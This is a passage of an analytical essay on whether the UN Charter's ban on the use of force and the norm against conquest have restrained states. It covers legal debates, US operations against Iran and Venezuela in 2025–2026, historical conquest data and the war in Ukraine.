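The Security Council's five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, can each veto a resolution. The Council could recommend the defence of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. On 7 April 2026, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The Hormuz crisis* (2026), Russia and China vetoed a resolution to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that 11 of the 15 members had voted for. The Council therefore cannot act against the states most capable of starting a very large war. The great powers designed it that way to keep their own freedom of action. When a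 veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can condemn a state's actions, but it cannot compel the state to stop.

### What the Nicaragua judgment added

In the early 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan harbours and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It said it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was helping other rebels. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew from the Court's compulsory jurisdiction while the case was pending, and in 1986 the Court ruled against it.

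The judges held that the ban on force is also customary law, which binds states independently of the Charter. They also narrowed self-defence, as the lawyer Davit Khachatryan explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The U.S. Strikes Against Venezuela and the Credibility of the Anti-Aggression Norm* (2026). Only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and supplying rebels with money, weapons or logistical help does not always reach that level. A state is responsible for rebels' actions only if it had effective control over the specific operations. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and if a state never reported it to the Council, a court may doubt that the state believed it was acting in self-defence. A state defending another also needs a request from the victim state.

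This leaves a gap between unlawful force and armed attack. If a government arms and trains rebels who fight in a neighbouring country, it has used force unlawfully but may not have carried out an armed attack. The neighbour can protest, sue or cut off trade, but it cannot lawfully bomb the rebels' training camp unless there was an armed attack. The gap keeps small clashes from turning into lawful wars, but it also leaves the victim of a long series of small attacks with few remedies. The United States has never accepted the gap and holds that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack.

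The Court also considered whether states could repeal the ban by breaking it. Customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, so frequent violations might seem to change it. The judges answered that a government confirms the rule exists when it breaks the rule but claims an exception. This reasoning is sensible as law, since otherwise aggressors could abolish the ban by ignoring it, but it is weak evidence about how states behave, because almost any war with a legal excuse would count as support for the rule.

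### How a rule without a police force could restrain

Muharemović (2026), in *Was the Prohibition of the Use of Force Ever Operationally Binding*, distinguishes strong constraint, which reliably deters even powerful states from attacking, from weak constraint, which makes an attack more damaging to the attacker and harder to justify. Muharemović concludes that Article 2(4) has only ever been a weak constraint on the Security Council's permanent members. Weak constraint could work through the need to justify an attack, the reactions of allies, or sanctions, and each would leave different evidence.

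A government that has to justify a war may choose a smaller war, or none, because it cannot find an argument that others would accept. Letters to the Security Council are poor evidence of this, since a government can decide to use force first and look for a legal justification afterwards. Records of a government dropping or shrinking an operation on legal advice would be much better evidence. Muharemović acknowledges that his cases cannot supply such records, because he chose only episodes in which a great power used force. Wars that a government considered and abandoned do not appear in his table or in any dataset of wars.

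Allies matter because even a superpower uses other countries' bases and intelligence. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to attack a third, so an ally that lends a base takes a legal risk. There is some evidence that law influences allies. According to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, an essay named after the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Britain at first cited international law in refusing to support the American attacks. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it let American forces use British bases, but only against missile sites involved in strikes on its allies in the region. Britain, the Netherlands and Colombia had also reportedly restricted intelligence that the United States could use to strike suspected drug boats. We cannot be sure that law was the real reason, since a government that fears an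 unpopular war also has reason to cite it. The restrictions did not stop either campaign.

An agreed rule also gives states with no direct stake in a dispute a reason to punish the violator. If the law determined the punishment, similar violations would bring similar penalties. Western states imposed heavy sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States faced nothing comparable after it invaded Iraq in 2003, and Muharemović finds that its operations in 2026 brought diplomatic consequences but no material sanctions. Alliances and power explain this pattern better than the law alone does, although the Charter probably made the coalition against Russia easier to assemble.

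### Franck and Henkin

In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), Thomas Franck, a professor at New York University, argued that state practice had destroyed the Charter's ban on force within 25 years. He blamed the spread of wars fought through rebels and proxies, the threat of nuclear war, and the superpowers' control of their own regions. In a guerrilla war, outsiders could seldom establish who had attacked whom, so both sides claimed self-defence. Franck also compared how the superpowers justified intervening in neighbouring countries. When American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, President Johnson said the aim was to prevent another communist state in the hemisphere. When Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968, Moscow told the Security Council that the matter concerned only the socialist states. Franck thought the underlying problem was that the rule did not match what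 governments saw as their national interest, which they usually put first.

Louis Henkin of Columbia University replied in 1971 that Franck had declared Article 2(4) dead too soon. In his view, Franck had judged the law only by its failures. Article 2(4) was meant to set a standard of conduct and help deter violations, and Henkin believed it had done both, although deterrence is as hard to prove between states as it is in criminal law. Traditional war between nations had become less frequent, and governments no longer regarded themselves as free to start one at will. Stone (1974), in *Force and The Charter*, thought Franck had read the ban too broadly, and that some of the supposed violations would be lawful under a narrower reading.

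The superpowers' conduct supports Franck's claim. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. The response to open attempts to take over a country better supports Henkin's. The Security Council authorized a war to reverse Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, and in March 2022 the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. Ginsburg (2022), in *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law*, points out that many of the 141 were not democracies. Governments of all kinds have borders to protect, so the rule has wider support than most.

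But a vote after an invasion does not show that the rule prevented other invasions. Henkin's causal claim is also hard to reconcile with Braumoeller's finding that the rate of uses of force per relevant pair of states hardly changed over two centuries. If the Charter had deterred force in general, that rate should have fallen after 1945. The data mix lawful and unlawful force, so they cannot measure compliance directly, but they suggest that any effect was confined to particular kinds of force.

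Franck later became more optimistic. His *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force* (2001) described a system that had adapted to the lack of a UN force, partly by letting states act more broadly in self-defence. But two years later, after the invasion of Iraq, he concluded that Article 2(4) had died again.

### Iraq in 2003

The American and British case for invading Iraq relied on an authorization the Security Council had given in 1990. Resolution 678 authorized force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. The ceasefire of 1991 required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and in November 2002 the Council declared in Resolution 1441 that Iraq was in breach of its obligations. The two governments argued that the breach had revived the 1990 authorization.

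Most international lawyers rejected this argument. Resolution 1441 had not authorized force, and France and Russia had announced that they would veto a new resolution that did. On the Anglo-American reading, two members could use the Council's authority for a war that the Council would not approve. The argument also depended on Iraq having the weapons, and Iraq had none. France and Germany openly opposed the invasion, and other states said they would accept it only with a new resolution. Secretary-General Kofi Annan later said that the invasion had not conformed to the Charter.

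The law professor Michael Glennon had made a more radical argument in the *New York Times*. He wrote that states had violated the ban so often that it no longer bound anyone, and that an attack would be lawful even without the Council's approval. Kohen, in *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?*, replied that this lacked a solid basis in legal reasoning. The two governments did not officially adopt Glennon's view. They claimed to have the Council's permission, and other governments could check that claim.

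### Iran in June 2025 and anticipatory self-defence

On 22 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, the United States attacked the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. To judge the claim that this was lawful self-defence, we need to know how early a state may use force to defend itself.

Article 51 mentions only an attack that "occurs", and some lawyers think a state must wait for one before using force. Many others accept anticipatory self-defence, the use of force against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. In later correspondence, the United States insisted that the need to act must be immediate and overwhelming, leaving no alternative and no time to deliberate. Just Security's *Iran's Conditions for Reopening Hormuz* (2026) gives a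 modern version of this test, which requires that the other side has decided to attack and that the attack is imminent.

A war that meets this test is pre-emptive. A preventive war, begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, does not meet it, whether the worry is the rival's nuclear programme or its AI laboratories. Those who would relax the test argue that a state which waits until a nuclear attack is imminent may have waited too long to stop it. Opponents reply that if fear of another state's future strength were enough, two states that feared each other would both be entitled to strike first.

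In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the United States justified its strikes on Iran as collective self-defence of Israel. It said the strikes were meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and remove the threat that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon. It cited Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024, attacks by Iranian-backed militias on American forces, and the failure of negotiations. The letter refers to a "potential nuclear device" but never calls an Iranian attack imminent, so its self-defence claim is in fact an argument for preventive war. The UN Secretary-General called the strikes a dangerous escalation, and Muharemović reports that most scholars considered them unlawful.

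### Venezuela in January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces struck targets in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York for trial. At least 32 Cuban security personnel died. For months the United States had called its attacks on suspected drug boats self-defence against "narco-terrorism", but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Michael Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, described this operation as law enforcement.

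On that view, Article 2(4) did not apply, so the United States needed no exception. Khachatryan answers that the legal test is whether a state used force on another's territory, whatever the state calls it. A country may not enforce its criminal law abroad without the other country's consent, and a sitting president is immune from arrest by foreign states. The older argument about narco-terrorism does not justify the operation either, because drug trafficking is not an armed attack, however many people it kills. When Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, they used no air strikes, yet the Security Council still asked Israel to make reparation.

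Muharemović considers the claim more dangerous than a far-fetched appeal to self-defence. A government that claims an exception such as self-defence accepts that it needs one, and the reasoning in the Nicaragua judgment depends on that acceptance, which is missing when a government denies using force at all. The United States had taken a similar approach before, when it seized Panama's leader on drug charges after invading the country in December 1989.

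Argentina, Israel and Paraguay supported the operation, while Brazil, China and South Africa condemned it as a violation of international law. The European Union called for respect for the Charter without saying who had violated it, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the legal question complex. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026), the researcher Rouven Diekjobst compares these reactions with the months of argument before the Iraq war and concludes that the most common one was apparent indifference. That seems to describe Washington's allies better than the rest of the world. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 member states, objected formally in the Security Council. A joint statement requires little of each member, but the same is true of many of the condemnations of 2003.

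### The war on Iran and the blockade

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. DW's *Iran war* (2026) reports that the two governments called the strikes pre-emptive. It was hard to argue that Iran posed an imminent threat, because the White House had said in June 2025 that its nuclear facilities were "obliterated".

The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) put more weight on a different claim. It called the operation the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way, and said the United States was defending both itself and Israel. If the fighting of June 2025 had only paused, the United States was resuming a war and did not need a new armed attack to justify doing so. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, repeated this argument in the US State Department's *Operation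 Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which appeared on 21 April, almost two months into the war. ThePrint noted that the department posted it online without sending it to the media.

The *Operation Epic Fury* essay offers a serious defense of the claim. It points out that a ceasefire suspends a war without ending it, and that the United States, Iran and Iran's allied militias had exchanged attacks repeatedly since 2019. It argues that lawyers who examine each strike separately miss the threat that the whole series creates. But in its letter the United States went back as far as the seizure of its embassy in Tehran in 1979. If a conflict can stay open that long, a ceasefire protects nobody, and Iran could claim the same right to resume the war whenever it chose. Even on this theory the new attack had to be necessary, and the essay concedes that Washington's changing explanations make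 that hard to show.

More than 100 experts in international law signed a letter calling the strikes a clear violation of the Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres also said they broke international law. Russia, China and Spain opposed the war, while Australia and Canada supported it. But Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later called it inconsistent with international law. The *Operation Epic Fury* essay lists France among the opponents, but Muharemović says that France and Germany condemned only Iran's counter-strikes.

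Iran's counter-strikes hit Gulf states that had not attacked it. The Security Council condemned the strikes in Resolution 2817, but the United States could have vetoed any resolution against its own attack. Because a Gulf state under attack could ask the United States for help, some American operations could be lawful collective self-defence within a war that most experts considered illegal from the start.

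The United States announced a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April, after a ceasefire had begun. The law of naval warfare requires a navy to declare a blockade publicly, enforce it effectively and apply it to all nations' ships alike. Opinio Juris' *A Blockade by the Book* (2026) argues that the American blockade met these conditions, partly because ships could still pass through the strait to ports outside Iran. The Charter governs whether a state may impose a blockade at all. A blockade is a use of force even if nobody fires, and the 1974 definition lists it as an act of aggression. It is therefore lawful only in self-defence or with the Council's authorization. If the war had neither justification, the blockade was unlawful even if it met the conditions of naval law.

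American forces also fired on merchant ships from countries outside the war. Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026) lists ships registered in Gambia, Botswana, Guinea-Bissau and Palau, and reports that one of these attacks killed three Indian sailors. In 1987, after an Iranian missile hit the American-flagged tanker *Sea Isle City*, the United States destroyed an Iranian oil platform and argued that an attack on a single ship justified self-defence. By that reasoning, Gambia could have claimed a right to use force against the United States in May 2026. The American argument did not persuade the International Court of Justice, so Gambia's would probably fail there too. But the United States could not easily reject Gambia's claim without giving up its own earlier position.

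In the Islamabad memorandum of 17 June, the United States agreed to lift the blockade within 30 days. Fighting resumed on 7 July, and Fakti.bg's *Iran* (2026) dates the current blockade from 14 July. On 26 November American forces disabled another ship from Palau as it left an Iranian port. Press TV's *Iran warns Persian Gulf states against cooperating with US naval blockade* (2026) reports that on 2 December Iran's foreign ministry cited Article 2(4) and warned neighbouring states that any state helping to enforce the blockade would be responsible for the consequences. Iran repeated its complaint at the Security Council the next day. Iran had itself broken Article 2(4) by attacking Gulf states, and those attacks weakened its warning because they gave its neighbours a lawful reason to keep American forces on their territory.

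### Collapse or a sign of life

The events of 2026 have revived the argument between Franck and Henkin. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli legal scholars, wrote of a "momentous gap" between lawyers, who mostly thought the war on Iran illegal, and governments, which mostly did not act as if it were. They said the Charter's rules on force might be effectively dead for the United States and its allies. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton replied that states showed no sign of general dissatisfaction with the rules. They argued that if the attackers had believed other states agreed with them, they could have asked the Security Council or the General Assembly for support.

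Muharemović treats the swift condemnation as evidence that the rule is resilient. Condemnation by law professors is weak evidence of that, since their support for the Charter was never in doubt. Governments' statements and actions are more informative, and they are mixed. Diekjobst warned in mid-January that the ban might disappear from public argument. Less than two months later the United States, which had denied that the rule applied in Venezuela, again wrote to the Security Council to claim self-defence. So the rule's decline was not simply one-way, but the letter came ten days after the war began, and nothing in it suggests that the law affected the decision to attack. According to Global Issues' *World News in Brief* (2026), Guterres said in a speech in Salamanca on 6 November that the unlawful use of force was becoming normal.

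In the four American operations, the Charter did not stop a permanent member that had decided to fight, but these cases cannot show how often it helped persuade one not to. They are also limited evidence about the long peace, because the United States annexed no territory in any of them. It set out to disarm or remove a government, or to force it to change course. Ginsburg thinks the rule has always been less clear about overthrowing governments than about taking land. If the Charter has restrained powerful states at all, the evidence is most likely to be in the record of conquest.

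## Whether the ban on conquest changed what states do

For centuries, a state that won land in a war generally became its lawful owner, and other governments recognised it as such. The UN Charter formally ended that right. Conquest is a better test of the law than most uses of force because it is easier to identify. Governments can argue for years about whether an air strike was self-defence, but researchers can tell whether a border moved, and they have records of such changes going back two centuries.

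### The pact of 1928

The law turned against conquest before 1945. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which 63 states eventually joined, governments renounced war as a means of settling disputes. Little more than a decade after it was signed, almost all of those states were at war. The pact's reputation never recovered, but Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that it transformed international politics.

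They argue that the ban changed what a victor gained legally from a war. Before 1928, a victor could claim legal title to the land it had taken, however weak its reasons for going to war. Once war was illegal, victory no longer gave title, and other states could refuse to recognize the new border. The United States did so in 1932, after Japan seized Manchuria, and the League of Nations followed. Without recognition, a conqueror has to guard land that other states still regard as someone else's.

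With 18 law students, Hathaway and Shapiro examined all the known cases since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict. Their op-ed for the *New York Times*, which also ran as Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, gives these averages:

| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conquests | one every 10 months | one every 4 years |
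| Territory taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| Yearly chance that a given state suffers a conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The number of conquests per year fell by about 78 percent and the area taken by about 95 percent, so the average conquest shrank from roughly the size of Britain to less than a quarter of that. Each state's risk of conquest fell by 87 percent, partly because the number of states grew. With a constant number of states, the risk would have fallen by 78 percent.

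States still conquered land between 1929 and 1948, but they had to give nearly all of it back. The Allies did more than restore the borders of 1939. They also undid conquests that Japan and Italy had made earlier in the 1930s, returning Manchuria to China and restoring Ethiopia's independence. Hathaway and Shapiro take this as evidence that the Allies treated 1928 as the legal dividing line, with the Soviet Union as the one major exception among the victors. The Allies did not follow that line exactly, because Japan also lost Taiwan and Korea, which it had acquired in 1895 and 1910.

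Critics have found two larger problems. The first, raised by the History News Network, is that the conquerors gave the land back because they had lost a world war, and the pact had not stopped them from taking it. The second is that *The Internationalists* compares an average for 1816–1928 with later averages, which hides any decline within the first period. According to *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, an essay on the book, Hathaway and Shapiro's own data show the area conquered falling after the 1890s and returning to its 1820s level by the 1920s. Gregory Brazeal, who reviewed the book, also concludes that 1928 was no turning point in their data. He adds that some of the legal changes they credit to the pact had begun earlier, for example with a 1907 convention against using force to collect debts.

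Hathaway and Shapiro accept that the pact took time to work and that postwar institutions helped, according to ISSF's *Roundtable XXI 15*, a scholarly discussion of their book. They maintain that those institutions could not have existed without the pact. That may be right, but counts of conquests cannot test it. The counts show a large fall in conquest but give little reason to date it to 1928.

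### Borders that moved and states that vanished

In 2001, the political scientist Mark Zacher argued that the change came more gradually, as states began to share an expectation that nobody would change borders by force. He called this the territorial integrity norm. In his account, it emerged between the world wars, was generally accepted by 1975 and then became part of international institutions. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) reprints Zacher's counts of territorial conflicts between states. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

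| Period | Territorial conflicts | Territory changed hands | Share | Changes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

Territory changed hands about as often per decade after 1945 as in the nineteenth century, though the rate per state fell because there were many more states. Zacher emphasized the drop in the share of conflicts in which territory changed hands. That share fell mainly because he counted three times as many conflicts per decade after 1945 as in 1815–1917. States may have fought over land more often and gained it less, but much of the drop seems to arise because his postwar list includes smaller clashes than the earlier ones do. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, reports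 that Zacher's share for 1951–2000 was 27 percent, and that it rose to 59 percent when the political scientist Dan Altman applied consistent criteria.

The evidence is stronger for the survival of whole states. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as formally losing control of foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, one state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. At that pace, about 27 more would have died since 1945, or considerably more if the risk per state had stayed the same. But outright absorptions have been very rare. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within seven months.

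Two features of the count complicate the comparison. To correct the European bias of the Correlates of War list, Fazal's *State Membership in the International System* adds early states that had only signed treaties with Britain or France. Colonial empires took over many of these states, and by 1945 few remained, so part of the fall in state death reflects the end of colonial expansion. Her definition also covers some occupations, so she counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths.

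Invaders often installed a friendlier government instead of annexing territory. The Soviet Union did this in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did it in Cambodia after invading in 1978. Neither moved the border by more than a few contested islands. Fazal thinks the norm led powerful states towards this kind of intervention. If so, it protected borders much better than it protected the governments or people inside them.

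### Altman's revision

Altman thinks most postwar conquests were so small that earlier studies overlooked them. In a 2017 article, he distinguished three ways of taking land. The first is brute force, as when Germany took France in 1940 by defeating its army. The second is coercion, as when Germany took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 by threatening war. The third is the fait accompli, in which a state seizes a limited piece of land and gambles that the other side will give it up rather than fight. He classes Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea as a fait accompli.

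*Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) reports 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory. The 112 include 28 immediate attempts by the victim to take the land back, so there were 84 separate episodes. The list excludes conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so some of the largest conquests are missing.

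Of the 112 grabs, 82 took place from 1945 onward, or about 1.1 a year, the same rate as between 1918 and 1944. The number of states grew a great deal, so the average state became less likely to lose land this way, but these small seizures did not become rarer worldwide. Successful threats nearly disappeared, falling from 11 in the earlier period to two in the 72 years from 1945.

States that attempted conquest changed their targets. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) used a wider dataset that included attempts to conquer entire states. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Later challengers more often took a small area first and then tried to avoid a war. O'Mahoney reports from the article that the share of conquest attempts aimed at uninhabited places rose from 28 percent before 1980 to 60 percent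 afterwards, and the share aimed at places without a garrison rose from 31 to 60 percent.

The trend therefore depends heavily on what one counts. States kept seizing territory, but conquest came to affect far fewer people. The Economist found in 2022 that, with small islands and unpopulated areas left out, attempts in Altman's data fall from about one a year to almost none. Using Correlates of War data, it also estimated that conquest gave about 1 percent of the world's population new rulers in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. In the forty years before 2022, leaving out Ukraine, the figure was about 0.001 percent, almost all of it from the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

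Most land grabs do not start wars, though in a third of the 84 episodes the victim tried to retake the land at once. The attacker can badly misjudge the victim's response. In 1982, Argentina expected Britain to accept the loss of the Falkland Islands, but Britain fought to retake them. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of Kashmir, and India fought to drive them out. Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book argues that misjudged seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

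Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the land's resources or ethnic ties usually could not explain why governments would run such risks for a reef or a ridge. They argue that officers often seize land to win promotion or political office, especially where the army is politically powerful. A legal ban that works by making conquest unprofitable for the country would have little effect on an officer who gains personally from it.

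Altman also concludes that states became warier of war and changed their methods of conquest to avoid it, which makes the change in conquest a symptom of war's decline. Taking an empty island by force breaks the ban as clearly as taking a province does. If the ban were responsible for the change, both should have become rarer, but only the seizures likely to provoke a war did.

O'Mahoney explains the same pattern differently. In his theory, war stopped being an accepted way to settle disputes, so states chose actions that look less like war, such as seizing an unguarded island. His theory also accounts for changes that Altman's does not address. States signed peace treaties after more than 70 percent of interstate wars before 1950 but after only 15 percent since, and by one count no state has formally declared war since 1945. When one side had captured land, fewer than 5 percent of peace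 agreements before 1919 restored the old borders, compared with more than 90 percent after 1970.

Fear of war alone does not easily explain the restored borders, since in those cases the war had already happened. But O'Mahoney's theory can explain almost any behaviour, because it counts both obedience and a well-disguised violation as effects of the norm. The shift towards targets without garrisons seems to favour Altman, because a garrison makes armed resistance much more likely without changing whose land it is.

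### Separating law from everything else that changed

Nuclear weapons, American dominance and the UN Charter all arrived around 1945, and decolonization followed within two decades. Any of them could have reduced conquest. Nuclear weapons made some wars too dangerous to start, the United States defended allies that might otherwise have lost land, and decolonization halted colonial expansion and created dozens of new states with an interest in keeping their borders. Comparing conquest before and after 1945 cannot separate these effects, so the more useful studies examine cases where the explanations predict different outcomes.

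Hensel and Frederick (2017), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, measured the norm's strength by the treaties states had signed. Some treaties, starting with the League of Nations Covenant, forbid taking land by force. Others, most of them signed since the mid-1960s, commit members to respect each other's borders in general. The study compared both kinds of treaty with territorial claims from 1816 to 2001.

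The general promises were associated with fewer new claims and fewer claims ending in conquest. The narrower bans on force, which more closely resemble Article 2(4), were associated with more new claims. Neither kind consistently made governments less likely to use or threaten force over an existing claim. This fits Altman's finding that small seizures continued and Braumoeller's finding that states used force about as readily as before.

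The study controlled for the value of the land, recent clashes, the balance of power between the two states and whether both were democracies, but its listed controls omitted nuclear weapons and American protection. The causation could also be reversed, since governments that don't want more land have the least to lose by promising to respect borders.

*The Vanishing Peace*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, compared neighbours that had agreed on their border with neighbours that disputed it, from 1816 to 2001. A norm that protects recognized borders should help the first group most, whereas a general fear of war should restrain both. As the norm strengthened, neighbours with settled borders became far less likely to go to war than similar neighbours with contested ones. Friendly countries also settle borders more easily, but that was already true in the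 nineteenth century, so it does not readily explain why the gap grew. This is probably the best evidence that an agreed border itself came to protect states from war.

*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) points the other way. It tested whether states in the developing world became less likely to die after 1945. It also looked at "territorial contenders", groups that control territory much as a state does but are not recognized as sovereign. Only the contenders became less likely to die. The familiar finding that sovereign states also became less likely to die disappeared when the study left out the developed world.

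If a universal norm had protected sovereign states, the effect should have appeared in the developing world, where many states were too weak to defend themselves. But the earlier result seems to depend on the richer countries, many of which also had alliances with the United States, American troops on their soil or nuclear weapons. The developing world had relatively few recognized sovereign states before 1945, and state death is rare, so a real improvement there could be hard to detect. The dependence on richer countries weakens the claim that the norm saved states everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about whether the norm protected borders, because a state can lose a province and survive.

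### Restraint among the empires

Kerry Goettlich disputes the usual contrast between the Charter era and a nineteenth century in which might made right. He finds that between 1815 and 1914 European states took no territory from one another's established colonies, even while they conquered much of Africa and Asia. In the data he uses, competition for colonies was behind four of the 29 wars between European powers in 1715–1814 and none of the 18 in the following century.

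His explanation is an "etiquette of thieves" among the empires, which regarded one another as civilized, denied that status to the peoples they ruled, and treated the colonial boundaries they had agreed on as binding. Inside Europe, nationalists could justify a war by claiming to unite a people with its homeland, but Europeans did not accept that argument for colonies.

Goettlich's evidence for how this worked comes from crises that nearly led to war. In 1885, Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, and Britain had promised to defend Afghanistan. Russia based its claim to Panjdeh on the argument that it lay outside Afghanistan, not on right of victory. The joint boundary commission continued its work during the crisis, and Russia eventually kept Panjdeh in exchange for other land. Goettlich sees a similar respect for agreed claims in the 1898 confrontation between Britain and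 France at Fashoda, in Sudan.

Great powers could therefore respect one another's borders without nuclear weapons, a UN or a dominant United States. But the colonial rivals also avoided fighting over other matters in those years, and Goettlich accepts that their restraint depended partly on this. When they went to war in 1914, the fighting spread to the colonies, and the victors divided Germany's among themselves as League of Nations mandates.

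He thinks states are more likely to change how they apply today's norm than to abandon it. As in the nineteenth century, powerful states might go on respecting one another's territory while deciding that some weaker countries do not fully qualify for the same protection. Vladimir Putin made this kind of argument when he claimed that Ukraine was never a real state.

### Ukraine

Russia took Crimea in 2014 with little fighting, and Ukraine did not try to take it back. It was a typical fait accompli, except that more than two million people lived there. The invasion of February 2022 broke with the modern pattern because Russia attacked the capital of a large country and tried to bring down its government. That September, Russia announced that it was annexing four more regions, none of which it fully controlled.

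Most governments refused to accept Russia's annexations of Ukrainian territory. In March 2014 the General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. In October 2022 it rejected the new annexations by 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions. Russia avoided claiming a right of conquest. It held referendums under occupation and called the war a "special military operation".

Far fewer states were willing to bear the cost of punishing Russia. Western sanctions after 2014 were limited, and Fazal thinks this weak response probably emboldened Putin. The 2022 sanctions were much heavier and came with weapons for Ukraine, but China, India and most other countries outside the Western alliances did not join them. Ukraine's army did more than any vote or sanction to stop Russia from taking the whole country.

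American support for the rule has also weakened. The United States recognized Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. In February 2025 it voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed 93 to 18, with 65 abstentions. Donald Trump has threatened to take over Greenland and the Panama Canal. Hathaway and Shapiro, who had credited the rule with ending conquest, warn in *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) that such threats are eroding it. Fazal, in an essay excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back*, worries most about a settlement that gives Russia land and international recognition of its claim to it.

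No such settlement exists yet. Deschide.MD's *Manevra prin care Trump vrea să-i împace și pe Putin* reports that in early November 2026 Russia held about 99 percent of Luhansk, while Ukraine still held more than 20 percent of Donetsk, including the fortified cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. Russia demands the rest of both regions, which together make up the Donbas. According to Fakti's *Putin wants all of Donbas before new peace talks*, Ukraine refuses to give up more land but would accept a freeze along the current front line as the basis for a deal.

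The United States proposed a way around this at talks in Abu Dhabi in November. According to Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc*, Ukraine would redraw the administrative boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk to exclude the cities it still holds. Russia could then claim to have conquered both regions completely without Ukraine surrendering a city. Ukraine rejected the plan, and a Ukrainian source said the country would never recognize Russia's gains in law or in practice. Axadle's *Russia and Ukraine Report Progress in Peace Talks* reports that the talks produced a large prisoner exchange but no agreement on territory, although negotiators on both sides spoke of progress.

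Even a willing Ukrainian government could not easily cede the land. Vesti.bg's *Москва постави условие за мир* notes that the constitution requires a referendum on ceding territory, which Ukraine cannot legally hold under martial law. A freeze without recognition therefore seems more plausible than a formal transfer. Northern Cyprus has been in that position since Turkey invaded in 1974. Only Turkey recognizes its government, and it cannot trade directly with the European Union. Russia might escape such penalties. Deschide.MD reports that Washington is also prepared to offer it a return to the European energy market, although EU laws are an obstacle. If that happened, Russia would hold the land and regain much of its trade, and few governments would still be accepting economic losses to support Ukraine's remaining legal claim.

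## Nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and American power as explanations

Western governments have armed Ukraine without sending troops to fight for it, and Russia has so far avoided open war with the NATO countries that supply the weapons. Both sides have nuclear weapons, and fear of nuclear war is also the most common explanation for the long peace. The other main explanations are trade, democracy and American power. Each explanation predicts peace between a different set of states.

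### Nuclear deterrence

A government has little to gain from a nuclear attack if the victim can still destroy its cities afterwards. Strategists call this ability to retaliate second-strike capability. If an attacker destroys 95 percent of a country's 300 warheads, the remaining fifteen could still destroy fifteen cities, and hardly any gain would justify that loss. Nuclear powers therefore hide warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, or protect them in hardened silos. In a crisis, a country whose weapons are vulnerable has a reason to fire them before it loses them, which gives its rival a reason to fire even sooner.

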